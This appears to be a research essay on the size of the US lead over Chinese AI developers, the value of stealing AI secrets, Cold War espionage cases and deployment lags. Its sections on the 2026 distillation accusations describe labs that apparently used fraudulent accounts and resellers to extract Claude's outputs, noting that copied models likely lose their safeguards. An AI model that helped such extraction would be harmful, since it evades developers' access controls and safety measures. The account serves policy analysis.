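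A day later, Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5 in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 did so in two, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models. AISI still estimated that open models usually lag by four to seven months.

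### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. CAISI estimated that V4 was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 solved 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. But on a private software test, which developers could not have practised for, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points to independent measurements in which the gap stays roughly constant, while CAISI's results show it widening. However, CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, which makes it less likely that it chose them to get a particular result.

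Two broad indexes can also give different estimates of the same lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but about five months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives heavy weight to short programming jobs and tasks that models carry out as agents, where K3 was strong.

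Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. Converting such a figure into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best models improve by 3 per cent a month, a follower 3 per cent behind needs about a month to catch up, but near the top of a test the same 3 per cent may take a year.

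Comparing open models with closed ones is also slightly different from comparing countries, since some American models are open and some Chinese ones are closed. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. The actual lag was probably shorter because the best closed models had just improved unusually fast. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

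Nearly all these estimates count from release dates, because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished training a model. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. If American companies hold their models back for six weeks and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the true gap is six weeks longer than the measured one. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out.

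Most estimates also measure the lead backwards, by counting the months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The value of a secret depends instead on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3, scaling01's backward-looking estimate was about five months, but the same article forecasts that Chinese models will not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. A backward-looking estimate does not change when the leader releases a much better model, because the leader still passed the follower's level on the same date. This may partly explain how the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index could grow quickly in late 2026 while AISI's estimate for open models stayed at four to seven months.

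The measured gap already reflects past copying. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China developed itself from those it derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Without this copying, the gap would presumably be longer. The measured gap is therefore a fair starting point for valuing one more theft, but it understates what American companies would gain by keeping all their secrets.

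### The usable window

Suppose that a follower would have a technique working in T months without stealing it. Collecting the technique takes c months and absorbing it takes a further a months. The usable window, the time for which the theft still gives an advantage, is then:

Window = max(0, T − c − a)

With T = 9, c = 2 and a = 3, the stolen technique works after five months and the window is four months. If T is 4.5, there is no window, because the follower's own researchers would have the technique working half a month before the stolen version.

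T includes any time the follower would need to absorb a published version. In the earlier example of a method the rival was about to publish, publication was one month away and absorption took two, so T was three months and an immediate theft had a one-month window. T also starts to shrink before collection begins. If the leader has already had a technique for three months when the follower hears of it, only six months of a nine-month advantage remain, and the window in the nine-month example shrinks from four months to one.

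The value of the time gained is the length of the window in months multiplied by the value of a month's advantage. At the $50 million a month used earlier, a four-month window is worth $200 million, excluding any savings in research costs. If T drops to seven months, the window halves, and a month would have to be worth twice as much to make up for it. If T drops to five months, the thief gains no time, so the window is worth nothing regardless of the value of a month.

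The table uses some of the published gaps as stand-ins for T. Epoch AI estimates that even with full knowledge of a new model, a company would still have about three months of training work, which is a reasonable guide to the absorption time for a major technique. The two months for collection and the half-month to get stolen weights running are assumptions.

| Gap used as T | T in months | Window for a technique (c = 2, a = 3) | Window for weights (c = 2, a = 0.5) |
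|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best open models, early 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 in CAISI's tests, April 2026 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Forecast for matching Mythos Preview | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |

A difference of three months between two estimates can thus decide whether stealing a technique is worth anything. A collector who is unsure which estimate to believe should not just average them. If T is equally likely to be three months or nine, the window is either zero or four months, so its expected length is two months, whereas using the average T of six months would give only one. Uncertainty about T raises the expected window because a late theft can waste money but cannot produce a negative window.

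The gap between whole models is also only a rough guide to how soon a follower will discover a particular technique. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. With the times assumed above, a Chinese developer that started spying on the day of OpenAI's release would have had the stolen method working a month after R1 came out. A source already inside OpenAI could have started earlier and passed the method on faster.

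Such a permanent source could supply one technique after another. A follower that copied everything this way would stay c + a months behind the leader instead of T months. In the example, the gap would be five months instead of nine. Copying alone would never bring the follower closer than that. To overtake the leader, it would also need an advantage of its own, such as a better technique, more chips or faster deployment.

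### Worthless or decisive?

A short lead can be used to argue that secrets are nearly worthless, because they go out of date before a thief can benefit from them, or that they are decisive, because a few months can change who is ahead. The first argument is about how long a secret stays useful, and the second is about how valuable each month of that time is. A short lead often affects both.

Suppose two developers are racing to the same milestone and only the first to arrive gains anything. Luck makes the leader's actual margin vary around its expected lead, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of four months. If the expected lead is nine months, the follower has a 1.2 per cent chance of winning, and gaining one month raises it to 2.3 per cent. If the expected lead is three months, gaining one month raises the follower's chance from 23 to 31 per cent, so the month is worth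 about eight times as much.

Although each month gained is worth more in a closer race, copying everything is worth less because there are fewer months to gain. In this example, a thief who copies everything ends up five months behind, whatever the original lead. If that lead was nine months, the theft raises the thief's chance of winning from 1.2 to 10.6 per cent. With a six-month lead, the chance rises only from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent, and with a lead of five months or less, the theft adds nothing.

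A single secret can become more valuable as the overall lead shrinks if the follower would still need a long time to discover that particular technique. Suppose a technique is worth four months of progress and has a usable window of four months. A follower nine months behind that steals it is still five months behind. A follower only three months behind moves one month ahead and stays there until the window closes, if nothing else changes. This is possible only if the follower was already better than the leader at something else.

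Months also matter more when someone has a deadline. AISI regards the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. If repairs to vulnerable software take five months and attackers are six months behind, a theft that saves the attackers two months leaves the software exposed for one month. If the attackers were twelve months behind, the same theft would not expose it.

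The expiry argument is usually stronger where benefits build up gradually, as with sales of a slightly better chatbot, because no single month is decisive. It is also stronger for a technique that several laboratories are close to finding, or one that a thief would need a new training run to use. The case for decisive secrets is strongest for material that a thief can use almost immediately, such as the weights of an unreleased model, in a contest where being first brings a lasting advantage. With a gap of four to eight months, and on the assumptions in the table, a thief would have zero to three months left with most training techniques and 1.5 to 5.5 months with stolen weights.

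The owner of a secret only has to keep it for a limited time. With T = 9 and a = 3, security measures that raised the collection time from two months to six would remove the whole window, even if the thief eventually succeeded.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps to develop its successors could change both how long a lead lasts and how much each month of it is worth. If research everywhere goes twice as fast, followers rediscover techniques in half the time, but each month of lead represents twice as much progress.

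In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Huxiu cites this increase as one reason for the growing American lead. It also cites a rise at OpenAI, where the work that AI agents do for each researcher per day grew from the equivalent of half a working day to 5.7 days.

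Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

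Both reports may be accurate, because Anthropic measured who does the work and Google DeepMind measured how fast its models improve. A model can lead a quarter of a company's research without speeding up progress by a quarter, for example if its experiments still have to wait for chips. The long-run data also leave the effect of AI-led research unclear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But it dates the acceleration to April 2024, long before AI led much research, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

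If the pace does double generally, the effect on a secret's value will depend on whether spies and engineers speed up too. The table applies a doubling to the earlier example and counts a month's advantage at the old pace as one unit of value.

| Case | T | c | a | Window | Worth of a month | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Research twice as fast | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
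| Research and absorption twice as fast | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Research, absorption and collection twice as fast | 4.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The secret keeps its full value only if collection and absorption speed up as much as AI progress does. That seems unlikely for methods such as recruiting an employee, which depends on winning a person's trust, though AI could make it faster to copy files or collect a model's outputs. Absorption may also remain slow for a follower that is short of chips. A month's advantage could be worth more than the two units assumed in the table if progress made now also speeds up later progress. At five units, a secret with a one-month window would be worth more than it was at the old pace, but one with no window would still be worth nothing.

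The result is different if only the leader's research accelerates. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and doubles its pace, while the follower continues as before. After six months, the leader has made 12 months of progress at the old rate and the follower has made six, so the gap has grown to 15 months of work at the follower's pace. With the same collection and absorption times, the window for the leader's newest techniques grows from four months to ten.

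## What copying a rival's technology has gained

Any figure for what a country gained by copying its rivals depends on an estimate of how it would have developed otherwise, which nobody can observe. The evidence for such an estimate is unusually good for East Germany, because its spies' records survived.

### East German industrial espionage

The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, collected technical secrets from Western companies, mainly through engineers and other mid-ranking employees. Western export controls prevented East German firms from buying much of this technology. Stasi evaluators entered each item in a database with its date, source and keywords, then passed the material to state enterprises and research institutes. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate what the spying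 was worth.

In their 2017 working paper of the same title, the economists Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 branches of industry. About two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics. For each branch in West and East Germany, they calculated total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more in the three years after the Stasi had received a lot of information about a branch relative to its output. They allowed for lasting differences between branches, events that affected every branch in the same year, the size of the gap at the start, and patent applications, a measure of ordinary research. In the 2017 version, an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output, or one standard deviation, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

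This correlation could be misleading if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had probably not chosen. One version used informants who were already active in 1970, and another used the losses when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger estimates than the main analysis, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also checked 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's material, and found no similar link between the material and those countries' progress in catching up with West Germany.

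According to the published version of the study, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 per cent, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 version put the gain at 6.5 per cent and 4.6 billion euros. The estimate more than doubled between versions, which suggests that the study is more reliable on whether espionage raised productivity than on how much.

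Even the larger figure is small compared with the productivity gap between West and East Germany. In the 2017 version, West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, and would have been about 3.1 times as productive without the spying. In computers and electronics, the Stasi's main target, spying slowed the growth of the gap but did not reverse it. West German productivity in that industry rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

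The programme still looks very cheap. The head of the foreign intelligence branch told a parliamentary committee that its operational budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche marks a year. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 estimate of the benefit, converted into the money of the time, was 7.3 billion Deutsche marks. But that budget does not include what factories spent getting stolen technology to work, and the economists advised caution about these figures.

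A small number of items seem to have produced much of the gain. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and in the 2017 estimates an item with that rating narrowed the gap more than 70 times as much as an average item. The ratings were an imperfect guide, since items rated "valuable" had no measurable effect while some rated lower did. Espionage also worked best in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany. An item's effect there was about 12 times as large as in the industries furthest behind, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers presumably need to be nearly able to develop a technology themselves before they can use stolen information about it. Chinese AI developers easily meet that condition, although copying also saves less time when the gap is so small.

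The spying seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while patenting in West Germany did not change. Enterprises could send the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted, which must have made it tempting to wait for stolen technology instead of developing their own. Meyersson said of espionage as a way to keep up, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site.

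In November 1986, the head of the East German optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents on the one-megabit memory chip and samples of it. The Stasi's sources delivered the main material between May and September 1988. Chipmakers replaced their products every few years, so the delay used up much of whatever advantage the documents could give. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying the Stasi's databases, argues that industrial espionage worked well when East Germany copied IBM's mainframe computers but not when it tried to copy advanced chips.

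Macrakis was enthusiastic about the calculations by the economists Glitz and Meyersson, according to Georgia Tech, where she taught, although she considers the espionage ultimately a failure and they call it a success. Both judgements can be right, because Glitz and Meyersson measured productivity up to 1989, whereas Macrakis asked whether East Germany had built an industry that could innovate. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, is more sceptical about the Stasi's economic relevance and describes how it wasted considerable time and resources in the case of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies. One case cannot disprove an average across 16 industries, but it is consistent with the finding that most of what the Stasi collected made little difference.

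The East German figures probably overstate what a similar programme would gain today. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) points out that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. East Germany also had few legal ways to obtain Western technology, so a stolen document often had no substitute. A Chinese AI company can read published papers, download open models and hire people who have worked in the United States, so a stolen document adds only what those sources lack.

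### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet programme "months or even years", according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that they saved about two years.

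According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), a Soviet agent passed on a British report in October 1941 which concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet bomb project, saw the report about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

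The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Some of the atoms in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously, and the neutrons they release would set off a simple bomb too early. The Americans therefore designed a bomb that uses explosives to crush the plutonium very quickly. Fuchs described the problem and the solution to the Soviets, whose first bomb copied the American design.

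Estimates of the time saved differ partly because they depend on how good Soviet physicists were. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, independently calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Holloway thinks their colleagues could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

It is also unclear how often a lack of knowledge delayed the Soviet bomb project. In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, a gain that came from seizing material rather than from espionage. Later, the first plutonium production reactor had to close for a year. Although the project's speed alarmed Washington, it was well behind its own schedule, since Kurchatov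 had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947. If the supply of plutonium determined the test date, a finished blueprint could not bring the test forward by all the time it saved the designers.

The warning about spontaneous fission may have been an exception. Soviet scientists could not have discovered the problem until their reactors had made plutonium for them to examine. By then only the bomb's design would have been holding up the test, so any time spent on redesign would have delayed it.

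Some of the most useful information was public. The bombing of Hiroshima proved to everyone that an atomic bomb worked, and two weeks later Stalin made building one the state's highest priority. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people. Estimates of what the Soviet Union gained from espionage will be larger if they include the effect of information that Moscow could have learned from the news.

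The evidence has also emerged slowly. Kurchatov had to hide the source of his information even from his own scientists, who later discovered that some of what they had admired as his intuition had come from spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had only just identified Oscar Seborer, who passed on secrets about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Removing one spy might have changed little, because another in the same programme could have supplied the same facts.

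### How distillation works

Distillation does not require a spy inside the rival company. A developer that wants to improve its own model, the student, sends many requests to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, for example by running the code or checking the result of a calculation. It then trains the student to produce the rest, by adjusting the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

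Loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the request and the earlier part of the answer. A token adds 2.3 to the loss when p is 0.1, but only 0.2 once training has raised p to 0.8. After many such adjustments, the student tends to answer similar requests as the teacher would.

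An outsider distilling a company's model usually sees only the token the model chose, while the company can see the probability the model gave to every possible next token. The outsider therefore learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries tasks and receives scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which DeepSeek had Claude provide these scores by grading answers against a set of criteria. Developers also ask a teacher to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. With reinforcement learning, the student learns partly from its own attempts, which avoids some of the limits of copying answers.

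Through distillation, a student model learns the behaviour that requests elicit from the teacher, such as breaking a problem into steps, choosing when to use a software tool or correcting a program after an error. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn to do the same. But the student's developer does not obtain the teacher's weights, its training code or a list of the experiments that failed. Those would help in building the next model, whereas distilled answers mostly help the student approach the current teacher's performance.

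The result also depends on the student model. Of the models distilled from R1, the small one learned far less than the large one. Abilities that the copier's requests never draw on may not transfer at all. Safeguards may not transfer either, because a student whose training data includes no examples of the teacher refusing dangerous requests has no refusals to copy. Anthropic thinks illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

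Distillation can be far quicker than the Stasi's deliveries. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If collecting answers takes only days and training on them is also quick, the copier has time to benefit even when the leader is only a few months ahead. However, outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer keeps for internal use, because they cannot collect its answers.

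### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it reported that the companies got round this by using resellers and large networks of accounts. It attributed the requests to the three companies based on technical data such as network addresses. Some of the data led to individual DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

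The number of exchanges differed greatly between companies. The last column of the table shows how long each company's exchanges would have to be on average to total 4 billion tokens, roughly the amount that was enough to distil R1.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Average length needed for 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers | About 27,000 tokens |
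| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision | About 1,200 tokens |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | About 300 tokens |

MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, could easily have collected enough for a distillation on that scale, and Moonshot probably could have too. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent. It seems to have been collecting grades and specialised examples more than trying to copy Claude as a whole. It may also have made requests that Anthropic did not detect, or used other companies' models more heavily.

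Anthropic stated that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but gave no figure. It competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns justified those controls. Its evidence about who sent the requests is much stronger than its evidence about how much the answers helped the companies.

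In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing groups, mainly Chinese ones, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies do not match the full abilities of American models but sell for less. On that account, distillation helps the copiers win customers from American companies more than it helps them overtake those companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that developers who rely on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, because American companies would get better at detecting and disrupting distillation. Those defenses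 would hurt the copiers' next models, but models already trained on the answers would keep the abilities they gained.

The American government made its most detailed accusation in September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026). The agencies concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

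The agencies also reported that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and that MiniMax had used several versions of Claude and Gemini for its M2 model. Some of the conduct they described was not distillation. MiniMax, for example, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and analyse its own software. This may well have saved its engineers time, as it might for any customer, without passing any ability to MiniMax's model.

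China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded smears, and its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress in AI to technological self-reliance (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Stan notes that the ministry answered none of the specific allegations and that, as far as was publicly known by 10 September, neither had the companies. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little even if the charge is false. In September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek denied an earlier suspicion that the model had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web data used to train its base model would have included some text written by AI.

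### How much distillation explains

The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 came out after both releases.

| American model on the list | Public release | DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
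| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Experimental V3.2, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

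The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI release name. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could also refer to GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, and each of the American models came out early enough to help with one of them. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not yet on sale in mid-2025, when the agencies' stated period ends. The period may be wrong, or the agencies may have listed every American model they could connect with DeepSeek, including some that DeepSeek only tested.

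Moonshot's list has similar oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, and separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", a nickname for the same model. Such entries would make sense if the list was compiled from requests or software settings, but they make the list a poor guide to which data went into which Chinese model.

The dates matter because the original R1 did much to convince people that China was catching up. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to help with it. None of these was a reasoning model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is not on the list, and it hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's worked solutions as training examples, but the list does not show that it obtained R1's most important ability, reasoning, by copying an American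 reasoning model.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it omits the true cost of data from distillation. Buying the data would have added little, since 4 billion tokens cost $60,000 at the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for the output of its mid-range models in 2025. The agencies may have meant the cost of producing equally good data without distilling another model, which might have been far higher. DeepSeek's spending on earlier research and hardware is still a much larger omission.

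The agencies had weak grounds for inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the companies' work. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before refining it, so even 15 billion tokens from American models would equal only about 0.1 per cent of that. But a small share can still matter a lot, because developers use such examples late in training, when a few billion well-chosen tokens can turn an ordinary language model into a good reasoner. The number of tokens is therefore not enough to determine whether distillation was central or marginal.

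The companies' spending is more informative. MiniMax and Z.AI used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Companies that only copied would be unlikely to need so much of that work, although some of it may have been processing copied data. DeepSeek also could not have learned its memory-saving methods from a chatbot's answers.

Test results give some support to the American account. DeepSeek's V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but did far worse on a private software test. A model trained on another model's answers to familiar types of problem might show this pattern, but so might one whose developer had prepared it for public tests without such training.

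The three agencies concluded that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" and less expensive, but did not say by how many months. Epoch AI was somewhat more specific, judging that distillation could narrow the gap several-fold. If so, it would help Chinese developers a great deal, but they would still depend on their own chips and research. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and comparing the results. The Chinese companies are in the best position to do this, but they have little reason to publish what they find.

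If American companies block most distillation, the effect on later Chinese models will provide a rougher test of how much Chinese developers had depended on copying. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew in the months after the September accusation, but American developers also released several much stronger models in that time, so the wider gap is not yet a measure of that dependence.

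## How deployment speed changes the value

A country gains no military or commercial advantage from a model, whether it developed or copied it, until people use it. The deployment lag, which is the time between having a capability and using it at scale, can last years in an army headquarters and days in a hacking group. The same intelligence report about a model can therefore have very different value to a defence planner and to someone who protects computer networks.

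### From a model to an advantage

An organisation first needs access to the model on computers its staff are allowed to use for their work. It then has to test the model's security and reliability, connect it to existing data and equipment, and teach staff to use it. The largest gains often also require reorganising the work.

Access and testing alone can take most of a year. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to its three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available first, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The following June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT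 to arrive in "early July". It arrived on 31 August, for unclassified work only, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Claude never arrived, because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on limits to its use in surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Integration is harder for systems that soldiers use in combat. OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, according to a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, so troops cannot build them into weapons or sensors, or rely on them once an enemy has cut communications. A programme to equip American command centres with AI tools took 18 months to produce a minimum working version and six more to deploy it worldwide. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) presents those two years as a success.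 Plumb used to run the office that led the programme, so the judgement may be generous, but it gives an idea of what counts as fast.

Reorganisation can take decades. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factory owners gained much more from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory to suit than from simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, which brought little benefit.

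### The case that months matter little

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce new technologies first, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of national power give too much weight to innovation. In testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) cautioned that this argument mainly concerns long-run economic growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security.

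In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extended the idea to armed forces. They classify AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies and working methods adapt to it. An armed force needs many engineers to adapt such a technology to its many uses, and must draw most of them from civilian industry. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, though Ding and Dafoe allow that adoption may be faster now.

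Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia had some excellent electrical weapons. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to learn from the Russian navy's mine school. Russia also pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. One of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen to unencrypted Russian marching orders. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness is unlikely to fully explain its difficulties with electrical technology.

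A foreign intelligence officer who judged Russia by its best electrical device would have badly overestimated its army. Counting telephones and trained signallers would have been far more useful. One historical case is weak evidence for a general rule, but it illustrates how a country's best technology can mislead an observer about its forces.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that a state's capacity to adopt a military innovation depends on having both the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training and operations. An innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, disrupts what the force regards as its main task, or threatens powerful groups such as fighter pilots. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was so good with battleships that it first thought of carriers as a source of spotter planes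 for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and overtook the British.

The article in The Cipher Brief draws a strong conclusion from such delays. It calls an American lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint, since armed forces take years to absorb AI. That does not quite follow. If the leader gets a model L months before the follower, and their deployment lags are D₁ and D₂, then:

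Leader's lead in use = L + D₂ − D₁

Suppose the lead, L, is seven months. If both armed forces take 36 months to deploy the model, the leader still fields it seven months earlier. If the follower takes only 24 months, it fields the model five months before the leader. A short lead in models therefore loses its importance when the two sides' deployment lags differ by more than the lead. Long lags matter indirectly, because the lags of two slow organisations can more easily differ by a year than those of two fast ones.

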